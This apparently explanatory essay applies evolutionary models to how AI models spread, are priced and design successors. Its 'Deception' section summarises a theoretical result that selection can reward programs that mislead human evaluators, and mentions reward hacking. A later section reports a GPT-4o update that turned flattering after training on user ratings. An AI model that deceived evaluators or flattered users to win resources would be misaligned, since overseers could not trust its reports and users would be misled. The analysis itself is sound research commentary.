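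Selection and bias cancel when r^(N−1) equals the bias. For a tenfold bias, this happens at about N = 48 if r = 1.05 and at about N = 232 if r = 1.01. Because the effect of selection grows exponentially with N, selection always outweighs a fixed bias in a large enough population. In a small population, the variants developers offer affect the outcome more than users' preferences do.

A small N is easy to find among AI models, because a company whose administrator picks the model for 5,000 employees counts as one individual in the population. If ten such companies copied one another's decisions, N would be 10, and the left-hand column of the table would apply even though the decisions affected 50,000 people.

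The bias can also favour the better type, as one would hope when developers are trying to improve a model. If they propose B ten times as often as A, B prevails about 94 per cent of the time in a population of ten, compared with 61 per cent without bias. Someone who saw only the outcome might credit users' good judgement for a result that came mostly from what developers proposed.

### The Price equation

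The Price equation separates these two influences for any trait, without assuming that variation is rare or that the population has a fixed size. George Price published it in 1970. Let z be a trait, such as the number of languages a model supports, and let w be the number of offspring that each parent leaves. Write Δz for the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. Bars denote averages over the parents, Cov is the covariance and E the average. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

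**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.**

In the Price equation, the selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(w·Δz)/w̄, is the average change between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any data and predicts nothing by itself.

Suppose three base models support 2, 4 and 12 languages, an average of 6, and developers make 1, 2 and 9 fine-tunes of them, respectively. If the fine-tunes kept all their parents' languages, the new average would be 118/12, or about 9.8, so selection alone would add 3.8 languages. Suppose instead that every fine-tune supports only English. The average then falls to 1, even though developers prefer to start from multilingual models. The total change is −5, so the transmission term must be −8.8.

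Exact copying makes the transmission term zero, so it never appears in the basic Moran process. Random copying errors also leave it near zero if they raise the trait as often as they lower it. Directed variation makes it systematically positive or negative, because a person or another model changes the new variant towards a goal. A nonzero term doesn't prove design, however, since most random mutations in organisms are harmful and lower average fitness.

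The split between selection and transmission also depends on which models we count. A developer who trains 20 candidates and publishes the best one has selected among them. Anyone who sees only published models will record a single child that is better than its parent, and so count the developer's selection in the transmission term.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues looked for such systematic changes in the Hugging Face family trees. They compared models by their metadata, structured records of a model's licence, languages, task and software library, and repeated the analysis on the model cards, the longer descriptions that developers write. They kept only fine-tuning links, so that every model had one parent.

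Siblings were more alike than parent and child, whereas independent random changes would make them less alike. Suppose each child changes a given entry with probability m, independently of its siblings. Parent and child then agree on that entry with probability 1 − m. If siblings rarely change to the same new value, they agree almost only when neither has changed, which has probability (1 − m)². At m = 0.15, close to the rate at which licences changed, parent and child would agree with probability 0.85 and siblings with probability about 0.72.

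A shared direction of change isn't enough to make siblings agree with each other more often than with their parent. If each child changes independently with probability m, and every change leads to the same new value, siblings agree when both or neither have changed, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². This exceeds 1 − m, the chance that a child matches its parent, only if m is above one half. So either most children change, or the changes cluster, with nearly all the children of certain parents changing in the same way.

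Siblings could cluster because their developers have similar aims or because of the software used. A fine-tuning tool that writes standard entries into every record would make siblings match each other and differ from their parent, regardless of how the models themselves changed. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Large families also dominate the comparison, since a model with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings and a model with two contributes one.

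The individual traits are stronger evidence of direction. Laufer and colleagues checked which way changes usually went between each pair of licences, then looked for the single ordering that best fitted those directions. Among the 20 most common licences, the best ordering matched 132 of 140 typical directions (94 per cent) and 84 per cent of individual changes. They expected an ordering to match only about half if changes were random. An ordering chosen to fit the data would probably match somewhat more than half even then, but 94 per cent is far above that.

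Licences moved from commercial terms, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0, sometimes in ways the parent's licence did not allow. The average child's model card was about half as long as its parent's. Language support shifted from several languages to English, although large families tend to grow from base models with many languages. The selection term in the real data is therefore probably positive and the transmission term clearly negative, the same signs as in the invented example of three base models.

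None of this shows whether the models got better, because the study drew on their records (licence, language tag and short description) and did not measure their weights or answers. The records also depend on developers' honesty and care. Naming a parent on a model hub is optional, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* points out that nobody checks whether the entry is correct.

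That study also offers better evidence that models inherit something from their parents. The researchers built 25 small family trees by repeated fine-tuning, using three base models and seven tasks, and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers in each task's data. Fine-tuning on a task raises these probabilities, and a child model keeps most of its parent's increase. Using the probabilities alone, the researchers' method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when they tested models on the original training examples, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for random guessing.

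Each step in these trees is directed variation, since the experimenter picks a task and the child gets better at it. In the Moran process, a parent cannot pass on an improvement that someone chose for it.

### Testing the effect of single changes

To measure how often a change helps, we need the distribution of fitness effects, meaning the proportions of new variants that are worse, no different or better. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, estimated it from 935 ablation experiments collected from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a model and measure how its performance changes.

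Of the 568 experiments that removed a component completely, 68 per cent made the model worse, 19 per cent made no real difference and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms Spiro uses for comparison, between 1 and 6 per cent of mutations are beneficial. He interprets the higher rate of improvement in the experiments as a measure of how much directed search gains over blind search.

The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. For most organisms, individual measurements weren't available, so he generated artificial samples from published summaries. This weakens his claim that the AI distribution has the same shape as those of fruit flies and yeast, which compares real data with reconstructed curves. It doesn't affect the 1 to 6 per cent figure, which comes directly from the published summaries.

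The 13 per cent figure has a different problem. Spiro collected 140 experiments by hand, none of them beneficial, and used a language model to extract another 795 from papers, of which 15.3 per cent were beneficial. He attributes this to the hand-collected experiments all being removals, while the automated set also contained replacements, which can improve a model. But the 568 experiments behind the 13 per cent are all removals too. If they include the 140, the other 428 must contain all of the roughly 74 beneficial cases, a rate of about 17 per cent. Removals would then be beneficial about 17 per cent of the time in the automated set and never in the hand-collected set, a difference that replacements can't explain.

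Extraction errors are one possible cause. Spiro calculates each effect as the change in the reported score divided by the original score. For an error rate, where lower is better, this would count damage as an improvement unless the extraction step reversed the sign. The choice of papers could also matter. He picked landmark publications by hand, and these may describe designs in which every part is useful.

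Even a perfect count of ablations wouldn't measure directed variation. Developers propose a change because they expect it to help, whereas researchers usually remove a component to show that it was worth including, and expect the result to be worse. So neither the 68 per cent nor the 13 per cent estimates how often a developer's new idea succeeds, and neither can be used as μ in the calculation above.

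Spiro concludes from the similar shapes that the fitness landscape, meaning the performance of every possible design, determines the form of the distribution, and that the method of search changes only the share of variants that are beneficial. If he is right, it would matter less whether designers or random mutation propose new variants, since both would produce much the same mix of results.

Two of Spiro's findings support his view. The distributions were similar across computer vision, language and audio, so their shape doesn't seem to depend on the task. He also lists 14 design features that different research groups invented at least three times each, including attention, which lets a model weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. We would expect repeated invention if only a few designs work well. But researchers read one another's papers, so Spiro accepts that his counts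 of independent inventions are upper limits.

Other parts of his data are evidence against the claim. Complete removals made models worse 68 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for changes to settings. Both kinds of change act on the same landscape, so the mix of results depends on which changes people try. The gap between the manual and automated sets is further evidence of this, whatever its cause.

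The fitted shape also matches biology less closely than he suggests. He fits a gamma distribution to the harmful effects and gets a shape parameter of 0.65 for AI. He places this value within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range, and his estimates for fruit flies, mice and humans are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. He also notes that deliberately introduced faults in ordinary software have skewed, heavy-tailed effects, and concedes that the match in shape alone could be a general property of modular systems.

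A direct test would compare random changes to a model with changes developers make to improve the same model. If the landscape determines the form of the distribution of effects, the two distributions should differ only in the share of beneficial changes. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that the landscape determines what each change would do and the developer determines which changes get tried. The calculation with r = 1.05 depends on both.

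### Variants with several parents

All the trees above give each model one parent, but a merge has at least two. A common merging method averages the parents' weights position by position. This requires parents with the same structure, so merges usually combine relatives, such as two fine-tunes of one base model. Two paths then lead from the base to the merge, which a tree cannot represent.

Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis to keep the graph a tree. They found that merges were much rarer than other ways of deriving a model, but expect that nearly all models on Hugging Face could join a single connected network if merges become common. The method that recovers parents from probabilities can't represent merges.

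Distillation adds a parent that shares no weights with the new model. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek did this openly with six smaller models that it released alongside its R1 model in January 2025. It started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and trained them on about 800,000 examples it had prepared using R1. Each student took its starting weights from one firm's model and much of its style of reasoning from another's.

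A model can be distilled without its owner's consent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. These are allegations against competitors, based on Anthropic's own records. If they are accurate, Claude models have descendants at three rival firms even though their weights never left Anthropic, and a family tree based on weights would miss all of those descendants.

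When each model has two parents, we can no longer use ancestry to identify which variant has taken over. In the Moran process, each individual has one ancestor in any earlier generation, so a variant that is the ancestor of everyone has taken over. With two parents, the number of ancestors can double with each generation back, which would give 128 after seven generations, more than a population of 100 contains. A variant can therefore be an ancestor of every later model and still have contributed very little to any of them.

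The random walk also breaks down when a model mixes A and B, because the walk counts only copies of each. The Price equation can still handle such a model if we credit each parent with a fraction of the child. But an equal split is arbitrary when one parent supplied the weights and the other supplied 800,000 training examples, and a different split moves part of the change from the selection term to the transmission term.

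Clonal interference is also weaker when a model can have several parents. Variants A and B had to compete because no descendant could have the advantages of both. If a developer merges them, or distils one into the other, the result could have a relative fitness of up to 1.05 × 1.1 = 1.155 if the advantages multiply. A's improvement would then survive even though A disappeared. Merging doesn't guarantee this, because the two sets of changes can conflict, and the average of two good models can be worse than either.

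## Models that design their successors

So far, people have chosen how each new variant changes. If AI models designed their own successors, a variant's long-run success would also depend on how good its designs were. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) replaces random mutation with such design and works out when fitter programs win.

### A tree of programs

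Biologists' standard model of selection and mutation has a finite number of genotypes. Each genotype reproduces at a rate equal to its fitness, and its offspring mutate into other genotypes with fixed probabilities. Later mutations can undo earlier ones, so the population settles into a stable mix.

The fittest genotype need not dominate that mix, because mutations may make its offspring much less fit. Harris derives a formula for a population's growth rate around a bell-shaped fitness peak. With two traits and mutations as large as the peak is wide, a population around a peak of fitness 2 shrinks to 0.76 times its size each generation. With mutations of the same size, a population around a peak of fitness 1.5 that is ten times as wide grows by a factor of 1.36. Biologists call this advantage of flatter peaks "survival of the flattest."

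An AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. The number of possible one-terabyte programs has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a series of designs would practically never return to an earlier program. Harris therefore arranges programs in an infinite tree, with one-way links from each program to the successors it might design. Every program has one parent and can appear in only one generation.

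Two quantities drive the model.

- **Q_nm** is the probability that program m, when it produces a successor, produces program n. It depends on the program's code and the computer that runs it, and people don't control it.
- **f_m** is the fitness of program m, meaning the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. They could base it on test scores or on their own judgement.

Write y_n(t) for the amount of program n in generation t. The amounts in the next generation are

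**y(t + 1) = QF·y(t),**

where F is a matrix with the fitness values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The equation multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness, then divides the result among the possible successors in the proportions given by Q.

A program's share of the population is its amount divided by the total. Doubling every program's fitness doubles the total and leaves all the shares unchanged, so the model doesn't need a fixed population size.

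### Fitness now and fitness later

Suppose program A has fitness 2, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A and B each start with an amount of 1.

| Generations | Amount in A's line | Amount in B's line | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 7.6 | 79% |
| 10 | 2 | 57.7 | 97% |

A's advantage lasts one generation. In the Moran process it would be permanent, because offspring are exact copies, so A's descendants would keep a relative fitness of 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

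To compare lines over the long run, Harris defines the lineage exponent. If Z_n(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from an amount of 1, the exponent is

**g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.**

This is the long-run growth factor per generation of all the program's descendants combined. For B it is 1.5. For A it is 1, the limit of 2^(1/s) as the number of generations s grows; after ten generations 2^(1/s) is 1.07. Someone who tested only the two original programs would give A a third more computing power than B, even though B's descendants grow faster in the long run.

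### When fitness rises

With exact copying, selection always raises average fitness until only the fittest type is left, but this is not guaranteed when programs design their successors. In the example, average fitness falls from 1.75 to 1.21 after one generation, whereas with exact copies it would have risen to 1.79. It can even fall towards zero if every program designs a single successor half as fit as itself, because selection then has no better successors to favour.

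A capable AI system might design worse successors because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness could be necessary for later success.

Lineage exponents are more orderly, because a descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's. Suppose program R has fitness 1 and designs A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, and B's line grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation. B's descendants are also R's, so R's line contains at least 0.01 × 1.5^s programs after s further generations. The factor of 0.01 delays growth but doesn't change the long-run rate, since 0.01^(1/s) tends to 1. R's exponent is therefore 1.5, the same as B's. B's line overtakes A's after 14 generations.

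However, a descendant can have a lower exponent than its ancestor. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and the fitness differences halve with every generation. The original program has fitness 1 and an exponent of 2. Its weaker successor has fitness 0.5 and an exponent of 1, because its descendants' fitness can only approach 1 even if every generation improves. In the long run, only programs with no drop in exponent in their ancestry keep a share of the population.

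The takeover criterion compares these growth rates between two groups, S and T, that together include all programs. If S grows faster than T in the long run, S's share tends to 1. With growth factors of 1.5 for S and 1.4 for T, the ratio of S to T rises by about 7 per cent per generation, which eventually overcomes any starting disadvantage.

Growth rates may never converge, so the criterion compares S's lowest long-run rate with T's highest. If S's highest rate exceeds T's highest but S's lowest does not, S repeatedly comes close to a full takeover, but T may recover in between. Equal exponents don't determine the outcome either. A line whose fitness is always 1 and a line whose fitness is t/(t + 1) in generation t both have an exponent of 1, yet the second line's share shrinks to zero.

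### Locked copies

Harris proves that one sufficient condition for fitness to rise reliably is η-locking. Every program must have a probability of at least η (eta), a fixed number above zero, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies.

If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, f*. Almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

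The proof compares two groups. If f* is 2 and η is 0.1, the threshold can be any number between 1.8 and 2, such as 1.9. The first group contains every locked program with fitness above 1.9. Their offspring all stay in the group, so it grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation.

The programs outside the first group grow by a factor of at most 1.9. This holds directly for those with fitness of 1.9 or less. An unlocked program above the threshold has fitness of at most 2, and at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies that join the first group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the rest. By the takeover criterion, the first group takes over. The same argument works for any threshold just below 2, so fitness concentrates near 2.

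Locking reverses the result of the earlier example. If a tenth of A's offspring are locked copies with fitness 2, A's line still falls behind B's in the second generation. But the number of locked copies doubles each generation, and by the eighth generation A's line is ahead again, at 27.4 to B's 25.6.

A developer could achieve something similar by storing a good model and continuing to run it when its successors disappoint. But the stored copies would have to keep their share of computing power. A rule that retires models by age, like OpenAI's in ChatGPT, would take that share away if it covered every use of a model.

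A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Because that successor might have poor descendants, Harris proves only that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is at least η·f*, which is 0.2 in this example. Average fitness may keep going up and down.

The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without one each new program could be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring vastly outnumber the existing locked copies. If 10 per cent of its offspring are locked copies, 1 per cent are the next great improvement and 89 per cent don't work at all, then nearly 89 per cent of each generation can have fitness zero. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values, because the few good programs are so fit. Harris leaves open whether average fitness can also keep returning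 to low values.

Fitness in this model is only an allocation of computing power, and it may not match usefulness. Harris shows that expected usefulness converges to its value at f* if average usefulness at each fitness level is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. This does not rule out a single disastrous program. If 99.999 per cent of a million programs are close to f*, ten are not, and one of those might cause unlimited harm.

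### Deception

People might also allocate computing power to a program because it misled them. Harris models this by giving each program two independent features, its real capability and its deception strategy. Each contributes to fitness, so that

f = f_C + f_D.

Successors inherit deceptiveness and capability separately, so a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.

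With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, evolution maximises both capability and deception. Suppose capability can contribute at most 3 to fitness and deception at most 1, so the highest possible fitness is 4. By the earlier theorem, average fitness approaches 4. When it reaches 3.99, capability accounts for at most 3, so deception must account for at least 0.99.

The result describes the limit after infinitely many generations, and the population may take many generations to get close to it. If two equally capable lines of locked programs, one with full deception and one with none, have fitness values of 4 and 3, the deceptive line grows from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 32 generations. If deception adds only 1 per cent to fitness, this takes about 920 generations.

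According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks. If each counts as a generation, 32 generations would take nearly four years and 920 would take more than a century. A small reward for deception may therefore matter little in practice, while a large one could matter within a few years.

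Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the test (reward hacking), but selection would not specifically favour programs that deceive human evaluators.

The result depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If each unit of deception reduced capability by 1.5 units, perhaps because both compete for training time, the fittest program would have no deception. If capable programs were automatically better at deceiving people, objective tests would still favour a greater ability to deceive, although they would not reward its use. Evidence on how the two are related in real models would improve estimates of the risk more than further work on the limit theorem.

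### Premises that fail for real models

Harris's tree, like the family trees of Hugging Face models, cannot represent merged or distilled models. He acknowledges that it also rules out partial reuse of earlier systems.

The model leaves out strategic interaction. Each program's fitness stays the same regardless of which other programs exist, and programs can't communicate, form coalitions or study a successful rival before designing a successor. The design probabilities in Q also don't change with what people do, even if they catch a program cheating.

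Harris's model assumes an infinite population, so when program R designs B with probability 0.01, B starts with an amount of 0.01 and eventually takes over. A laboratory can only train whole models, so if it trained ten successors from R's designs, it would miss B about 90 per cent of the time.

Even if B appears, it could be lost by chance. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, as Haldane assumed, with a mean of 1.5, a line that starts with one copy of B dies out about 42 per cent of the time. Chance can also keep a locked copy from appearing. If A has exactly two offspring and each is a locked copy with probability 0.1, neither is locked 81 per cent of the time. A laboratory can protect a good design by storing it, but then the protection comes from people rather than the program.

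| | Moran process | Harris's model |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | Fixed at N | Can change, and only shares matter |
| New variants | Rare and undirected | Every program designs successors in each generation |
| Offspring | Exact copies | May differ completely from the parent |
| Drift | Can eliminate a better variant | Absent |
| Main result | Probability that one variant takes over | Which lineage takes over in the long run |

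The Moran process leaves out design, while drift is missing from Harris's model. Both take fitness as given, although firms influence it by deciding how much computing power a model gets. Neither can represent a variant whose fitness falls when a competitor appears.

### How much do models design today?

Harris's model assumes that the program determines its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how close the company's Claude models are to doing this. Its R&D Automation Index rates research and development tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people.

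Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means AL4, at which the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution on its own (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

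These are Anthropic's own figures, based on Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders can't check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also doesn't show whether the 26 per cent includes the decisions that shape a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, so a high score could come mostly from engineering.

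Between August and October 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

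Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also estimates about 1.4, by treating part of the recent gain as a one-off jump from a much larger training run.

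Readers can't settle the question from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic, since it relies on the company's cooperation.

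In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Even a reliable figure for the speed of progress wouldn't measure self-design, because progress could double while people still made every important decision, if AI did the coding and ran the experiments faster. METR described something close to this, in which researchers used AI mostly as an assistant and it had yet to make fully autonomous contributions. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. In that account, people propose ideas and the model tests them, which reverses the roles in Harris's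 tree.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion similarly in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

Anthropic's later statements also concern speed. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market launch that it might soon reach this threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed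 it. A laboratory could meet both conditions without any model having designed its successor.

OpenAI's stated goal is closer to Harris's premise. The Indian Express reports that the company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning. But the evidence from Anthropic suggests that people still choose most of the research directions.

The theorems require the probabilities in Q to stay fixed, whoever does the designing. Human designers don't meet that condition because they learn from results. A laboratory that discovered a model had fooled its evaluators would probably change both its tests and its training. An autonomous AI researcher might also change its designs after studying its rivals, so greater autonomy alone wouldn't make Harris's model accurate.

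## Fitness set by firms

The Moran process and Harris's model both take fitness as given. When AI models are for sale, providers set much of that fitness and can change it when a rival appears.

### Three meanings of fitness

When people call an AI model fit, they may mean that it has spread widely, that it tends to spread, or that it scores well on whatever its developer optimised in training.

In the Moran process, relative fitness r is a variant's tendency to spread, but how far the variant spreads also depends on chance. Two identical fine-tunes on Hugging Face could have the same r and still end up with 400 and 30 downloads.

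If fitness means how widely a model has spread, "the fittest model wins" is true by definition and predicts nothing. A prediction requires estimating a model's tendency to spread before the outcome is known. Developers can measure a model's training score before release, but that score only shows how well the model does what its developer chose to reward, which may not be what users want.

In the Moran process, relative fitness r is a property of the variant, but an AI model's tendency to spread also depends on factors outside its weights, including its price, whether people can try it free, whether it is the default, what else its subscription includes, how many chips it gets, and whether the provider still offers it.

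Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026, three weeks after introducing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest, by about 80 per cent and that of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20 per cent. Cheaper Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices. The lower price made Luna more attractive, but the models' weights probably didn't change, since OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving systems.

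### A model with prices

Suppose users weigh a model's value, v, against its price, p. We can measure both in units chosen so that a net gain of 1 multiplies the rate of copying by e, about 2.7. The newcomer's relative fitness is then

**r = exp[(v_new − v_old) − (p_new − p_old)].**

If the newcomer is worth 0.095 more and costs the same, r is about 1.1, and its chance of taking over all 100 places is 0.091. If the incumbent's provider then cuts its price by 0.095, the differences cancel, r falls to 1 and the chance to 0.01.

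| Response of the incumbent's provider | r | Newcomer's chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price | 1.1 | 0.091 |
| Cuts its price by 0.095 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cuts its price by 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.000007 |
| Cuts its price by 0.095 only while the newcomer holds ten or more places | 1.1, then 1 | 0.022 |

In the bottom row, the provider cuts its price only once the newcomer holds ten places. About 85 per cent of newcomers disappear before that, so the provider rarely has to. Yet the threat of a price cut reduces the newcomer's chance to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

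The price cut needed to lower a newcomer's relative fitness by 0.095 depends on how strongly users react to price. If a 1 per cent price cut makes a model spread about 1 per cent faster, the required cut is about 9 per cent. OpenAI's 20 per cent price cut for Terra would then reduce a rival newcomer's relative fitness from 1.1 to 0.88, and its chance of takeover to about four in ten million.

A fixed r predicts little because r depends on a price that the incumbent's provider can still change. The newcomer's provider can also anticipate that change when it sets its own price. Economists model this as a game and look for a pair of prices at which neither firm would gain by changing its own.

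For example, suppose two firms have the same cost c of serving a user, and each user picks the newcomer over the incumbent with odds of r to 1. A firm with a share s of the users earns (p − c)·s. If it raises its price by a small amount ε, it gains ε·s from the users who stay and loses (p − c)·s(1 − s)·ε from those who leave. The two amounts are equal when

p − c = 1/(1 − s).

A firm with half the users therefore charges 2 above cost, and one with more users charges more. If the newcomer is worth 0.095 more than the incumbent, its price settles about 0.063 higher. Users keep only about a third of the advantage, so r is 1.03 instead of 1.1, and the chance of taking over 100 places is 0.033. When the two firms are nearly matched, the general result is

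**ln r ≈ [(v_new − v_old) − (c_new − c_old)] / 3.**

Costs count as much as quality in this formula, so an incumbent that became 0.095 cheaper to serve would bring r back to 1 with no change to its weights. OpenAI reported savings of this kind in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, where one part of the engineering work helped to cut serving costs by 20 per cent and experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. The calculation assumes that firms maximise immediate profit, but a firm that wants to win customers early might charge less or even sell at a loss.

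Part of the price difference comes from the variant itself, because some models use fewer tokens for the same task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20 per cent less per input and output token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also claims that the newer model scored higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. Fewer tokens and a larger discount on repeated input would have to account for the rest of the saving.

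The provider chooses the price per token. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on 1 December. If users react to price as assumed above, the increase would halve both models' fitness relative to their rivals.

ChatGPT subscribers pay a flat fee, so a model's effective price for them depends mostly on how quickly it uses up their allowance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the two models partly on the grounds that they need fewer output tokens, which lets users do more within the limits that OpenAI itself sets.

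### A discount and what followed it

GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna were discounted on OpenRouter for a limited time in the summer of 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI's share of the platform's tokens rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, and exceeded 15 per cent on some days. Competitors lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about a quarter of Terra and Luna's gain came from other OpenAI models.

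The title refers to the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises once it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. Token use rose at most major developers over the period, but not at Anthropic. Most competitors therefore lost share in a growing market rather than existing traffic, as rivals did when Grok Code Fast 1 was free in Roo Code.

On 28 August OpenRouter reported that average daily token use was higher after the discount ended than during it, mostly because of a few very large customers. Some users may have found that the models suited their work. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect, in which an early match between a user's needs and a model leads to lasting use.

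The 30 July cut in list prices is another possible explanation. By late August, customers without the discount were still paying about 80 per cent less for Luna than its launch price. The figures don't separate the effect of this cut from that of the discount, and a few large customers could change the result by moving a single project. OpenRouter also sells access to these models, so it has an interest in showing that discounts work.

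A temporary discount can have a lasting effect in the Moran process. Suppose a newcomer with one of 100 places is as good as the incumbent, and a discount raises its relative fitness r to 1.22 until it holds 20 places. It reaches 20 with probability 0.18. The discount then ends, r returns to 1, and the newcomer takes over with probability 0.2. Its overall chance of takeover is therefore 0.037, compared with 0.01 without the discount.

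Providers also decide when free access ends. OpenRouter told users in *Updates to Our Free Tier* that two major providers that had long offered free use would switch to paid access within days. For someone who can't pay, such a model's fitness drops to zero on that date, even though the model is the same. OpenRouter responded by looking for more free capacity, so its decision also affected which models those users could try.

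### An update trained on user ratings

OpenAI reverted its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days, although the update had done well on its pre-release measures. On 2 May the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

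The update did well in automated tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. For a few days it was extremely successful, measured by number of copies.

User ratings helped shape the update, and complaints about flattery helped end it. The ratings and complaints disagreed partly because a rating covers one answer, while the harm from constant agreement builds up over many. OpenAI later said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. An r estimated from the trials would have predicted a successful launch.

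### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's conversational style. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

A Moran model can't represent this return because it gives no influence to people who prefer a type that no longer exists. The protesters also weren't a random sample of users. A small group with strong feelings can affect a provider's decision more than a large group with a mild preference, but in the Moran process a user's influence doesn't depend on how much they care.

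OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had already stopped making GPT-4o the default and limited it to paying subscribers. If the 0.1 per cent is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of the people counted couldn't have chosen it. Low usage can justify a withdrawal, but it doesn't measure how the model would have done if it had been offered on the same terms as its competitors.

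### A model that never reached the public

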